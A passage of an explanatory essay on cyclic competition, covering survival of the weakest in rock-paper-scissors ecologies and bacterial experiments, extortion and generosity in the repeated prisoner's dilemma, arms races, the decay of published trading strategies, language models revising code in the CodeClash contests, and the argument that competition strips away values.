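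Kei-ichi Tainaka described this effect in 1993, and Frean and Abraham (2001), in *Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest*, gave it its name. Suppose that members of a large population meet at random, and that the winner of a meeting sometimes replaces the loser with a copy of itself. Rock replaces scissors at a rate *P*ᵣ, paper replaces rock at a rate *P*ₚ, and scissors replace paper at a rate *P*ₛ. A higher rate means a stronger competitor. The shares *r*, *p* and *s* then change as follows:

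d*r*/dt = *r*(*P*ᵣ*s* − *P*ₚ*p*)

d*p*/dt = *p*(*P*ₚ*r* − *P*ₛ*s*)

d*s*/dt = *s*(*P*ₛ*p* − *P*ᵣ*r*)

With all three types present, the shares stay constant when every bracket is zero, which happens when:

rock : paper : scissors = *P*ₛ : *P*ᵣ : *P*ₚ

Rock's own rate appears in paper's place. If the other two rates stay at 1, the equilibrium shares are:

| Rock's rate | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
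| 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% | 17% |

Doubling the rate at which rock destroys scissors cuts rock's share from 33% to 25% and raises paper's to 50%. Only scissors keep paper in check, so when rock destroys them faster, paper spreads and replaces rock.

Doubling rock's rate helps rock at first. If all three shares start at a third, rock's share rises to about 41% as it replaces scissors. Paper then spreads to 67% of the population, and rock falls to about 12%. The shares repeat this cycle, and rock's average over each cycle is the 25% given in the table.

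By the formula, the type that beats the strongest has the largest share and the type that beats the weakest has the smallest, so the weakest type doesn't always have the largest share. *Stability and Evolution in Rock-paper-scissors Ecologies* (Mansfield, 2006) uses rates of 0.4 for rock, 0.6 for scissors and 1 for paper, which give rock 30%, scissors 50% and paper 20%. But in a simulation of 1,000 randomly mixing individuals with these rates, chance made the swings larger until paper, the strongest type, died out. Rock, the weakest, then replaced the remaining scissors.

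Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues (2008), in *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species*, explain why the weakest type, the one with the lowest rate, tends to be the last one left. Without chance, the population would follow one closed loop forever. Chance pushes it from loop to loop until some type runs out. When rock is the weakest type, paper is the rarest, so the loops pass closest to paper's extinction. For example, in a population of 10,000 with a rate of 0.2 for rock and 0.4 for the other two, rock and scissors never fall below about 65 each on the loop where paper falls to its last individual. Paper therefore almost always dies out first, leaving nothing that beats rock. Berr and colleagues found that the weakest type's chance of being the survivor approaches certainty as the population grows, although the average time this takes grows in proportion to the population.

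Berr and colleagues apply the result to the 2002 *E. coli* experiment, in which only the resistant strain survived in shaken flasks. Toxin makers kill sensitive cells quickly, while the other two strains spread slowly by outgrowing the strains they displace. From the measured growth rates, Berr and colleagues conclude that the resistant strain's advantage over the toxin makers was smaller than the sensitive strain's advantage over the resistant one. That makes the resistant strain the weakest of the three, so its survival fits the rule that the weakest strain survives.

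A different rule holds in populations of fewer than about 20. With only one individual of each type, the first replacement decides which type survives. Rock survives if scissors replace paper first, so its chance is *P*ₛ/(*P*ᵣ + *P*ₚ + *P*ₛ). The type with the best chance is the one involved in the fewest contests, which need not be the weakest. Yet a rock that doubles its rate still lowers its chance, from a third to a quarter if all three rates were equal before. Populations between about 20 and 100 fall between the two rules.

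### Three strains that poison one another

Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020), in *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains*, tested the effect in the laboratory with three engineered strains of *E. coli*, labeled red, green and blue, that each made a different toxin. Each strain was immune to its own toxin and to that of one other strain, so red killed green, green killed blue and blue killed red. The strains grew at similar rates, so the outcome depended on the toxins. When two strains competed on a plate, red eliminated green before day 5 and green eliminated blue by day 6. Blue was the weakest, since it needed 7 days to eliminate red.

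Liao and colleagues then mixed equal amounts of all three strains, spread them on plates at five different densities, and copied the growth onto fresh plates every day. Blue took over four of the five plates. On the fifth, a small patch of green survived red's first attack, and all three strains were still there after 30 days, with blue the most common. Blue also won when a robot placed the colonies in a regular grid.

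Blue's win had two possible explanations, however, because blue was both the weakest strain and the one that killed the strongest. To separate these explanations, Liao and colleagues swapped the immunity genes so that the cycle ran the other way, with red killing blue, blue killing green and green killing red. The toxins kept their relative strengths, so blue was still the weakest, but green now killed the strongest. Blue won again. The equilibrium formula would have given green the largest share in the reversed cycle, so the result supports the argument about which type dies out first. The weak strain kills its victim slowly enough for the victim to wipe out the third strain, and then gradually replaces the victim.

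The evidence is good but not extensive. Liao and colleagues ran each arrangement once at each density, so the repetition comes from the different densities and from the reversed cycle. In their computer model, the weakest strain did not always win. They kept the strongest and weakest toxins fixed and varied the third, running 100 simulations for each setting. When the third toxin was nearly as strong as the strongest, the weakest strain (blue) won. When it was nearly as weak as the weakest, the strain that made it usually won. In between, all three strains could coexist.

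The strongest strain, red, never won when the strains began mixed together, in a grid, in stripes or in three separate clusters. It could win only when they began as concentric rings, with red in the center, green around it and blue on the outside. Green then shielded red from blue, and if green destroyed blue before red got through, red had no enemy left.

### Longer cycles and other models

The difference from Berr and colleagues' strict rule may be partly due to how each model replaces the loser. In theirs, the winner takes the loser's place at once. In Liao and colleagues' model, a dead cell leaves an empty space that any neighbor can fill, including one that had no part in the killing. The effect appears in more than one model. *Environment driven oscillation in an off-lattice May–Leonard model* notes that researchers have confirmed it in several modified versions, and *Learning strategies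 for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance* (2025) reports it at both a higher and a lower rate of natural death.

The number of types matters more. In *Performance of weak species in the simplest generalization of the rock-paper-scissors model*, Avelino, de Oliveira and Trintin (2020) simulated four species and made one of them weaker. When all four coexisted, the weakest species' prey was the most abundant, and the weakest species no longer had an advantage.

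In a well-mixed loop where A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, A benefits from getting better at killing B. Fewer B means more C, and more C means fewer D, which is A's only enemy. In a loop of three, C would beat A, so the increase in C would hurt A. By the same reasoning, becoming stronger should hurt a type in a loop of five and help it in a loop of six.

An agent therefore has to trace the effects around the whole loop to know whether a stronger attack will help it, and in a real contest it may not know how long the loop is. Mansfield cites a 1991 calculation that in large competitive networks, 20–40% of the interactions that would be harmful between two species alone are beneficial once one counts indirect effects.

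### Good for the individual, bad for the type

If faster rocks make rock rarer, one might expect selection to favor slow rocks. In a well-mixed population it does the opposite. Suppose that a mutant rock replaces scissors at a rate of 2 instead of 1, and that paper beats both kinds of rock equally easily. The ratio of fast to ordinary rocks then grows at a proportional rate of:

(2 − 1) × *s*

Fast rocks outgrow ordinary ones as long as any scissors remain, so they take over, and rock as a whole falls from a third of the population to a quarter. Another mutation that again doubled the rate at which rocks beat scissors would spread in the same way and reduce rock to a sixth.

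Being fast still benefits each individual rock, since an ordinary rock among fast ones would face just as much paper and gain less from scissors. The harm comes from the extra paper, which all rocks face regardless of which ones let it spread. Frean and Abraham compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding animals to a shared pasture until the pasture is ruined. Here the shared resource is the scissors, which protect all rocks from paper. Frean and Abraham add that this tragedy helps preserve diversity instead of causing a collapse, because a type that keeps improving becomes rarer and so doesn't take over.

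Whether an agent gains by redesigning itself to be stronger depends on how much of its type it makes up. If it is one rock among many, it gains by improving, and if it holds back, the others will improve anyway. If its design makes up the whole type, perhaps because all the rocks are copies of it and change together, it bears the full loss from improving. It would then do better to stay weak, provided that no faster rock can enter.

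Liao and colleagues suggest that the poor results of the strain with the strongest toxin could work against the evolution of ever deadlier toxins. Their experiment compared strains with fixed toxins, so it can't show this. If a deadlier red cell gains space faster than the red cells around it, its descendants will replace them, even if the red strain then loses the competition for the plate. Restraint can evolve only if the harm from being too aggressive falls mainly on the aggressive cells themselves.

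### When restraint evolves

Limited movement can leave a stronger competitor worse off. If rocks live in separate patches, a patch of fast rocks soon uses up the scissors next to it and paper then overruns it, while patches of slower rocks survive. Fast rocks still outcompete slower ones within each patch, but patches of fast rocks disappear more often.

Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011), in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, tested this with toxin-making, sensitive and resistant *E. coli*. They watched the resistant strain, because resistance slows growth and later mutations can often make up for the loss, so this strain had the most room to improve. The bacteria lived in plates of small wells. Every 12 hours, a robot moved some of them to fresh food and carried a few cells from one well to another. The experiment had three versions, each with five copies:

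- All three strains were present, and cells could move only to adjoining wells.
- All three strains were present, and cells could move to any well.
- The resistant strain was alone, and cells could move only to adjoining wells.

After 36 transfers, Nahum and colleagues took eight resistant cells from each copy and let their descendants compete against the ancestral resistant strain. Those from the first version competed significantly worse than those from the other two, which did about equally well. Restraint therefore needed both the full cycle and limited movement.

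They checked several other explanations. Resistant cells had divided about equally often in all three versions, so those in the first version had not had less time to evolve. Limited movement by itself did not hold back fast mutants, because the resistant cells that lived alone improved the most. Splitting a strain into patches does slow the spread of a good mutation, but in computer simulations this explained only part of the difference. When the simulation shuffled the wells of resistant cells at the start of every round, so that fast growers no longer suffered the consequences of growing fast, restraint disappeared.

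The competition test measured how cells did against their ancestor, and Nahum and colleagues only presume that slower growth explains the poor results. In their longer simulations, the version with unlimited movement tended to lose strains after about 100 transfers, so all three strains might not have continued to coexist in that version of the experiment.

In a 2002 simulation on a grid, Craig Johnson and Ingo Seinen let the rate of one of three types evolve, and it stopped rising before it reached its maximum. They explained this as a balance between selection among individuals, which favors speed, and selection among small communities, which favors stability. Researchers disagree about how to describe the process, but a cycle is more stable when the rates are more equal. On a 30 × 30 grid, Mansfield found that the average time until one type took over ranged from about 100 generations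 with very uneven rates to about 370,000 with nearly equal ones.

Mansfield rejects the rest of the explanation because nobody can say where one community ends and the next begins on a continuous grid. If communities collapsed at some fixed level of instability, one might expect stability to be the same wherever evolution came to rest, but none of Mansfield's four measures of stability stayed constant across those points. In some unstable cases, the evolving type became especially aggressive. Mansfield prefers to speak of short-term and long-term self-interest. A type that invades too fast destroys the enemy of its enemy and is overrun, while one that invades too slowly loses to its neighbors. Nahum and colleagues think several ways of describing the process can be useful, because each focuses on a different part of it. Both sides accept the same mechanism, which is what matters to an agent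 deciding how hard to compete.

### Winning every match and losing the population

In repeated games, a strategy can outscore every opponent it meets and still die out. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores more in a single round, but over many rounds players can respond to each other's earlier choices.

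William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player who remembers only the last round can fix a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the opponent does. One use of this is extortion. For example, a player can make sure that:

own score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's score − 1)

The extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after it alone cooperated and 7/26 after it alone defected, and it always defects after both defected. As a result, the opponent can raise its score above 1 only by raising the extortioner's score three times as much. The extortioner never scores less than its opponent. The opponent does best by cooperating every time, which earns it 1.91 points a round and the extortioner 3.73.

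In a population, however, extortioners also meet each other. Each demands the larger share, so both end up defecting and getting 1 point. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, also ends up with 1 point against an extortioner, but gets 3 against itself. A few extortioners among tit-for-tat players would therefore quickly disappear, even though none of them ever loses a match.

Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed in 2013 that strategies of this kind are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. Extortioners could persist if they recognized one another and cooperated among themselves, but Adami and Hintze expected this advantage to be short-lived because other players would evolve to defeat the recognition, which would be another case of Red Queen dynamics.

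Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found in 2013 that the same mathematics also produces generous strategies, which do far better. A generous player might make sure that:

3 − own score = 2 × (3 − opponent's score)

Whenever the two players fall short of full cooperation, the generous player loses twice as much as its opponent, so it never scores more than its opponent. The two formulas together determine both players' scores when it meets the extortioner above.

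| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| An extortioner earns | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| A generous player earns | 1.4 | 3.0 |

An extortioner beats a generous player by 2.2 to 1.4 when they meet. But a player earns more by being generous than by being extortionate against either type of opponent, so in a large population the generous strategy replaces the extortionate one from any starting mix. Holding an opponent's score down helps only in a very small population, where that opponent is a large part of the competition. With the payoffs in the table, generous players earn more at every possible mix in populations of at least five. Stewart and Plotkin likewise found that generous strategies succeed in all but the smallest populations, even when evolution can choose from every possible strategy for the repeated game.

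People also seem to resist extortion. In a 2014 experiment by Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski, volunteers played against extortionate and generous computer programs. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but earned less in the long run than the generous ones, because people refused to cooperate fully with them, even at some loss to themselves.

Extortion can succeed where extortioners never meet each other. Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported in 2013 that it does well when two separate populations play against each other, and that it benefits the slower-evolving one. This is the Red King effect from the previous section, in which the faster-evolving population gives in because the other holds out.

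### Escalation in which everyone pays

In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides can do better by cooperating. In many contests, though, the prize is fixed, and competitors can change only how they divide it and how much they use up competing for it. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs analyzed how such contests escalate in an influential 1979 paper on arms races between and within species. One lineage adapts, its rival adapts in response, and both devote ever more resources to these adaptations without either gaining a lasting lead.

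In a simple contest, two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and each gets a share in proportion to its effort. If both make the same token effort, each gets 50, but either could then take nearly the whole prize by trying slightly harder. In the Nash equilibrium, each spends 25 to win 50 and keeps 25. With ten rivals, each spends 9 to win 10 and keeps only 1.

Now suppose that a redesign costing 10 makes every unit of effort count double, and that both rivals adjust their spending once they see each other's design. The amounts each one keeps are:

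| | Rival keeps the old design | Rival also redesigns |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old design | 25 | 11 |
| Redesign | 34 | 15 |

Redesigning is the best response in both columns, so both rivals redesign and each ends up with 15 instead of 25. They still split the prize evenly, but each has paid for a redesign. A rival that didn't redesign while the other did would get 11. In this example, redesigning is the better choice in both cases as long as it costs less than about 14. A more expensive improvement can leave both rivals better off, because it may no longer be worth matching.

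Nobody gains in the end because the prize doesn't grow. If the redesign also enlarged the prize, for example by letting trees gather more light in total instead of shading their neighbors, everyone could come out ahead.

The two sides of an arms race don't always escalate equally, which Dawkins and Krebs explained with their "life-dinner principle". A rabbit that loses a race with a fox loses its life, while the fox loses only a meal, so selection for speed is stronger on rabbits. An arms race can end when one side dies out, or when one or both sides reach a design that they gain nothing by changing. If it doesn't end, it may cycle. Dawkins and Krebs also suggested that contests within a species, such as males competing for mates, may help explain why many lineages grow larger over time and why some go extinct.

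### Selection that drives a population extinct

Predators show how better competitors can reduce their own numbers without any cycle of three types. Nahum and colleagues use the standard model, in which prey multiply at a rate β, each predator attacks at a rate λ, and predators die at a rate δ. At equilibrium the numbers are:

prey = δ/λ and predators = β/λ

A predator that attacks twice as efficiently ends up half as numerous, because it leaves half as many prey. It still displaces a less efficient predator wherever the two share prey, since it can live on prey too scarce to support its rival. As with the rocks, limited movement can favor restraint. Nahum and colleagues cite several experiments in which parasites evolved to be less harmful or less infectious when they could not spread far.

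In this model, the predators never disappear completely. Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams showed in 1994 that selection can go further and drive a population extinct when competition is asymmetric, meaning that larger or better-armed individuals take resources from the others and suffer less from them in return. As a simpler example than their model, suppose that each step up in body size reduces the number of animals a habitat can support by 5%, but reduces the competition a larger animal faces from its smaller neighbors by 10%. A slightly larger mutant then always does better than the animals around it, so size keeps increasing. A habitat that once supported a million animals supports about 5,900 after 100 steps and about one after 270, though chance would probably drive the population extinct well before that.

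The outcome depends on the advantage of being larger than one's neighbors continuing to exceed the harm from greater size. If each further step in size reduced the number of animals in the habitat by a larger share, eventually more than 10%, size would stop increasing at some intermediate value. The population would then be smaller than at the start, but it would survive.

There is some experimental evidence for the collapse. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives starvation by cooperating to form spores, but some mutants, called cheaters, contribute little to this and produce more than their share of the spores. In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer reported an experiment in which they mixed several cheaters separately with ordinary cells and put each mixture through repeated cycles of starvation and growth. Some cheaters persisted at high frequency without much effect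 on the total population, and others persisted after a severe crash. In one kind of mixture the cheaters died out and the ordinary cells survived, and in another the whole population went extinct.

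## Firms, traders and software agents that redesign themselves

A mutation that helps its carriers now can spread even if it later ruins the population, as cheating did among the soil bacteria. Competitors that plan can avoid some of this. They can predict how rivals will respond to a change before making it, hide the change, copy a winner, and store old designs to return to if a new one fails. Some of these abilities make an advantage last longer, but most shorten it.

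### What planning does to an advantage

Copying by rivals probably reduces the value of a redesign the most. Suppose a new design earns an extra gain *G* in its first month, and copying then shrinks that gain by 10% a month. The extra gains add up to 10*G* over the design's life, so a redesign that costs more than that never pays for itself. If faster copying shrinks the gain by 20% a month, the limit falls to 5*G*.

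Secrecy, by contrast, adds proportionally more to a design's value when rivals copy quickly. If rivals need six months to notice the design, it earns 6*G* more whether they then copy it slowly or quickly. That raises its lifetime value by 60% when copying is slow and by 120% when copying is fast. But secrecy is hard to keep, because a design usually has to be in use to earn anything, and using it shows it to rivals, as with the chess opening.

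A rival that sees a change coming can have its response ready on the first day, so the change earns nothing. Foresight can also persuade a competitor not to escalate. In the earlier contest over a prize of 100, each of two rivals keeps 25 if neither redesigns. One that redesigns alone keeps 34, and if both redesign, each keeps 15. Suppose the redesign costs the same again every year and the rival matches it from the second year on. The first to redesign then gains 9 in the first year and loses 10 in every later year. Holding back is better if the contest has more than about a one-half chance of continuing each year, provided each side expects the other to hold back too. Natural selection involves no such comparison, because a mutant's success this year doesn't depend on what rivals will do next year.

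Saving old designs helps an agent that has fallen behind. None of the yeast populations that lost their toxin or their immunity regained it within 1,000 generations, but a software agent that saves every version can restore an old one in minutes. If three designs beat one another in a cycle, an agent that has saved all three needs only to notice that the mix of rival designs has changed and restore the one that does best against it. This shortens the time a leader stays ahead, because its rivals don't have to reinvent the counter to an old design. Saved versions also make a failed redesign easy to reverse, so the agent can try more redesigns.

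If all competitors copy, forecast and keep archives, a cycle should therefore turn faster. Redesign may still be worthwhile, because the quarter-period rule compares an agent's redesign lag with the length of the cycle, and planning shortens both. Competitors suffer if their lag shrinks less than the cycle does.

### Banks that learn from competition

*The Red Queen in organizational evolution* (Barnett and Hansen, 1996) describes a loop in which a firm under competitive pressure looks for ways to improve. If it finds one, it becomes a stronger competitor, and its rivals have to search in turn. Their improvements then put pressure on the first firm to search again.

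Barnett and Hansen tested this on the failure rates of banks in Illinois. Ordinary models of competition relate a firm's chance of failing to the number of rivals it faces now. Theirs also included the competition the firm had faced in the past. They predicted that recent competition would help a bank survive, while competition long ago would harm it. They attributed the harm to a "competency trap", in which a firm keeps doing what worked against earlier rivals. They also expected harm when a bank's rivals came from many different periods, presumably because a lesson learned against one generation can be wrong for the next. Their estimates supported these predictions.

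A later study examined the founding and growth of the thousands of retail banks that operated in Illinois between 1900 and 1993. It found that the same loop led some banks to grow quickly and put heavy pressure on their rivals, and that it helped keep newcomers out.

Such evidence is hard to interpret because competition removes weak firms even if nobody learns anything. Suppose that half of all banks are strong for life and half are weak. In a crowded market, 5% of the strong banks and 20% of the weak ones fail each year. In a quiet market, the figures are 2% and 5%. After ten years, weak banks make up 15% of the survivors in the crowded market and 42% in the quiet one. If the quiet market then becomes just as crowded, 11.3% of its banks fail in the next year, compared with 7.3% in the market that was crowded all along. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for learning.

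This sorting doesn't explain the whole pattern. Weak banks that failed long ago stay gone, so if sorting were the only cause, old competition should still help the survivors, but Barnett and Hansen found that it hurt them. The benefit of recent competition is weaker evidence of learning, since some of it could come from sorting.

### Computer makers that moved

Barnett and Pontikes (2008), in *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia*, studied what happens when experienced competitors leave the market that shaped them. They first estimated how a firm's history of competition affected its survival in each of two computer markets, one of them for midrange computers, which fall between mainframes and personal computers. They then looked at firms that moved into a new market.

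Their evidence supported the claim that long exposure to competition adapts a firm to its market, which makes moving to another market riskier. Yet it also suggested that managers of these firms are especially inclined to move, because they take their record as proof that their firm is good at changing.

Such a record can mislead. Suppose 1,000 firms each make five big changes, every change has an 80% chance of success, and a failed change ends the firm. About 328 firms remain, each with five successes out of five. A manager who judged only by the firm's own record would put the chance of success close to 100%, because the failures all happened at firms that no longer exist.

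An agent that redesigns itself can make the same mistake. It has survived all its past redesigns, but it made them in one kind of contest. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in a different one, where it may be a specialist against rivals it will no longer meet. The statistical evidence has a weakness, though, because firms choose when to move. Some may have left a market because they were already in trouble there, which would make moving look more dangerous than it was.

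Avoiding competition is risky too. Barnett and McKendrick (2004), in *Why are some organizations more competitive than others?*, studied makers of hard disk drives. Large firms could soften competition and led in developing better technology, but they didn't become stronger competitors as small firms did. In this industry at least, protection from competition seems to have helped firms innovate but made them less competitive in most other ways.

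### Stock-picking rules after everyone has read them

Financial markets offer a cleaner test of how copying erodes an advantage, because researchers publish trading strategies on known dates. Many academic papers report that some feature of a company predicts its stock return. For example, stocks that have risen recently tend to keep rising, a pattern called momentum. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 such predictors from 80 studies. For each predictor, they built a portfolio that buys the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sells short the fifth with the lowest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

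A strategy can also seem to stop working because its original success was luck, since researchers try many predictors and some look good by chance. To separate luck from copying, McLean and Pontiff compared three periods: the years covered by the original study, the gap between the end of its data and publication (56 months on average), and the time after publication. If a predictor's return was luck, it should disappear as soon as the original data end. If the return was real and readers traded it away, it should hold up until publication and then fall. If it was a reward for taking risk, it should continue through all three periods.

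The average return in the original data was 0.58% a month. It was 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the first drop as the most that luck could explain, since some traders hear of a result before the journal prints it. On that reasoning, publication caused at least 32 percentage points of the later drop. McLean told Fortune (2012) that investors learn from the paper and trade on it, which moves prices and leaves less profit.

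They also broke the periods into smaller pieces. Subtracting the drops they report from the original average gives these approximate returns:

| Period | Return per month |
|---|---|
| Original data | 0.58% |
| First year after the data end | 0.58% |
| Remaining time before publication | Below 0.38% |
| First two years after publication | Below 0.38% |
| Third year | 0.17% |
| Fourth year | 0.15% |
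| Fifth year | 0.38% |
| Later years | 0.24% |

The second row is evidence against luck as the main explanation, because returns due to luck should have disappeared at once. It also suggests that researchers didn't choose end dates for their samples that flattered the results. Readers who traded immediately earned better returns than later readers for perhaps two years. McLean and Pontiff warn that the short periods are noisy, and the recovery in the fifth year may be only noise.

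Trading became cheaper and hedge funds grew over these decades, which might have lowered returns even without publication. McLean and Pontiff removed effects common to all predictors by comparing each one with the others in the same month, and publication still lowered returns by 53%.

Larger advantages attracted more copying, so predictors with higher original returns lost more after publication. Portfolios that relied on small, rarely traded or unusually volatile stocks kept higher returns, because those stocks are expensive or risky to trade, which made the strategies harder to copy. Trading volume rose in the affected stocks after publication, and short selling shifted towards stocks that were predicted to do badly. The returns of a newly published strategy also began to move more closely with those of other published strategies and less closely with those of unpublished ones. A trader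 who spreads money over ten famous strategies is therefore less diversified than they would expect from the strategies' separate histories.

Returns before trading costs fell from about 7% a year to about 3%. This is negative frequency dependence, but the evidence doesn't show a nontransitive cycle. A crowded strategy here settles at a lower profit, roughly where further copying no longer covers its cost and risk, whereas in rock-paper-scissors, paper starts to lose once it is common because players switch to scissors.

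The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. McLean and Pontiff's draft of May 2013, with 82 predictors, put the drop at about 10% before publication and 35% after it. Their final figures are much higher, so the estimate depends on which predictors are included. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang argued in 2020 that luck and tiny companies explain far more of the published patterns than these figures imply. They retested 452 patterns, giving the smallest stocks little weight, and 65% failed the usual test of statistical significance. This criticism bears on McLean and Pontiff's results because they weighted stocks equally in nearly every portfolio.

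In the same year, Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller reported on 241 patterns in 39 countries and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. Investors elsewhere can read the same journals, so publication alone can't be enough to remove an advantage. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to this kind of trading protect the advantage in other markets, which fits the finding that expensive trades keep their profits longer. None of these studies can include the strategies that funds discovered but never published, which are the ones secrecy may have protected.

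### Language models that rewrite their own programs

In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) studied self-optimization more directly, in contests where language models write programs and revise them between rounds. The programs compete in one of six arenas, including poker, tank combat and Core War. Before the games in each round, a model has up to 30 turns to inspect and change its code, and afterwards it receives detailed logs of the games. It retains nothing from earlier rounds except what it has written into its own files.

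Eight models played every possible pairing in every arena, with ten tournaments of 15 rounds each, for 1,680 tournaments in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall, followed closely by GPT-5 and o3, but no model was best everywhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only fourth in poker. The best models differed greatly in how they worked:

| Model | Elo | New files per tournament | Rounds in which it tested its changes |
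|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | More than 30 | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 21 | 50% |
| o3 | 1343 | Fewer than 5 | About 20% |

The code got messier as tournaments went on. People usually create most of a codebase's files early and then refine them, but the models kept adding files at an almost constant rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about 18 files per tournament that it never used after the round in which it made them. Many had near-duplicate names. The clutter doesn't seem to have decided these contests, since the model that created the most files came first and o3, which created hardly any, came close behind. Fifteen rounds may be too few, or the programs too small, for the disorder to matter. Yang and colleagues also found no correlation between winning and how much a model edited per round.

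The models were also poor at learning from results. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether each change had a basis in what the model had seen, and checked its judgments against human ratings of 100 cases. Every model outside the Claude family made changes without such a basis in more than 65% of rounds, and o3 did so in almost 80%. Models often read the first lines of one log and invented a reason for the loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 46% of rounds in the BattleSnake arena.

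A model that changes its program without a good reason and doesn't test the result is close to blind mutation, which is useful in evolution only because the variants that fail are discarded. In the earlier Core War experiment, a search procedure discarded failed variants for the language model, but in CodeClash each model had one line of descent and had to do its own selecting. The model o3 nearly matched the leaders while rarely testing anything, which suggests that its programs were good to begin with and that much of the later redesign added little.

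Even the best models won much less often after losing a round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss, and o3 fell from 65% to 26%. After five straight losses, every model won the next round less than 15% of the time. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that models can't rethink a failing strategy. But a model that never changed its program could produce similar figures, because a loss suggests that the opponent is strong. Suppose it wins 95% of rounds against seven tenths of its opponents and 15% against the rest. It then wins 71% overall but only 25% of the rounds after a loss. The results show that models rarely turned a bad matchup around, but not that losing made them worse.

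The results also don't look much like a cycle. In two-player Core War, the winner changed from one round to the next only 18% of the time, compared with about half the time for two evenly matched players. With six players, the winner changed 48% of the time, but chance alone would change it in five rounds out of six. For most pairs, one model seems to have written the better program and stayed ahead. Between models of unequal skill, redesigning every round was an arms race that hardly changed their ranking.

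In a further Core War test with three models, letting each model read its opponent's code from the previous round made little difference. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points, although it looked at the opponent's code in only 13% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked almost every time and did slightly worse. The test had only ten tournaments per pair, so these changes could be due to chance. But copying or countering an opponent clearly takes more than access to its code, since the models mostly failed to use it to find a best response.

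Programs written by people were much stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't win a single round against one expert's bot. Yang and colleagues also had models climb a ranking of 264 human-written Core War programs, beating each before facing the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached rank 205 and GPT-5 mini reached rank 260. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini got further, but rank 1 is probably the top of the ladder, because GPT-5 mini was the worst of the eight models at Core War in the main tournament and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best. If so, even the better models passed only about the weakest quarter of the human programs. All eight models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the specific failure rates are already out of date.

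### The argument that competition strips everything else away

A firm that drops a costly habit, or a model that deletes unused files, gives up something that doesn't help it win. Some writers fear that competition, given enough time, will remove everything of that kind. Nick Bostrom set out the worry in 2004 in *The Future of Human Evolution*, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave it its best-known form in 2014 in *Meditations on Moloch*. The argument has four premises:

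1. Designs that gather more resources spread, because they grow, multiply or attract imitators.
2. Some things that people value, such as leisure, beauty, care for the weak and perhaps consciousness, use resources that a competitor could spend on competing.
3. Sooner or later some competitor gives these things up, and the others have to do the same or shrink.
4. Nothing stops this before everything that doesn't help in competition is gone.

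The first premise is ordinary selection, and it holds wherever winning brings growth. The second is less secure, because valuing something needn't slow an agent down. An agent that loves art can gather resources in exactly the same way as one that wants paperclips and differ only in what it finally does with them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano named this the strategy-stealing assumption.

Suppose two agents earn 10% a year on what they own. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a tenth of its income on art. The second grows at 9% a year, so its size relative to the first halves about every 76 years. It can keep pace by putting off all the art until the rivalry is over, but if the rivalry never ends, it will never spend anything on art.

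In a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, a philosopher described competitors whose strategies others can't copy without giving up too much. He imagined agents that want only to expand and consume, and that would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants the galaxy for something else can't copy them without destroying what it wants. Moral limits, the need to protect fragile humans, and the time it takes to reflect could also be disadvantages. He was less sure that consciousness would disappear, since it may come with any mind capable of modeling itself.

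He also distinguished this problem from waste that all sides regret. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so a binding agreement would help them. Agents that value expansion for its own sake don't regret the waste and have no reason to sign one.

### What strategy cycles change

The third premise assumes a fixed target, so that giving something up makes an agent permanently more competitive. In a cycle, what helps now may become useless and later essential, like the immunity that the yeast lost.

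Whether competition removes such reserves depends on how much they slow growth. Suppose that lineages without a certain defense grow 1% a year faster, but that each year there is a 2% chance that an old enemy returns and kills nine tenths of them. Over a long time the enemy lowers their growth by 2% × ln 10, or 4.6% a year, so the defended lineages win. But the enemy typically stays away for about 35 years, and until it returns the defended lineages lag and their defense seems useless. If dropping the defense raised growth by 6% a year instead of 1%, the undefended lineages would win despite the disasters.

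Cycles can reward reserves. They also reward variety, because no single design beats all the others. The philosopher accepted this point. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, so evolution has no single scale of competitiveness to climb. A world of unlimited competition might contain many kinds of agents that keep changing, rather than endless copies of one kind.

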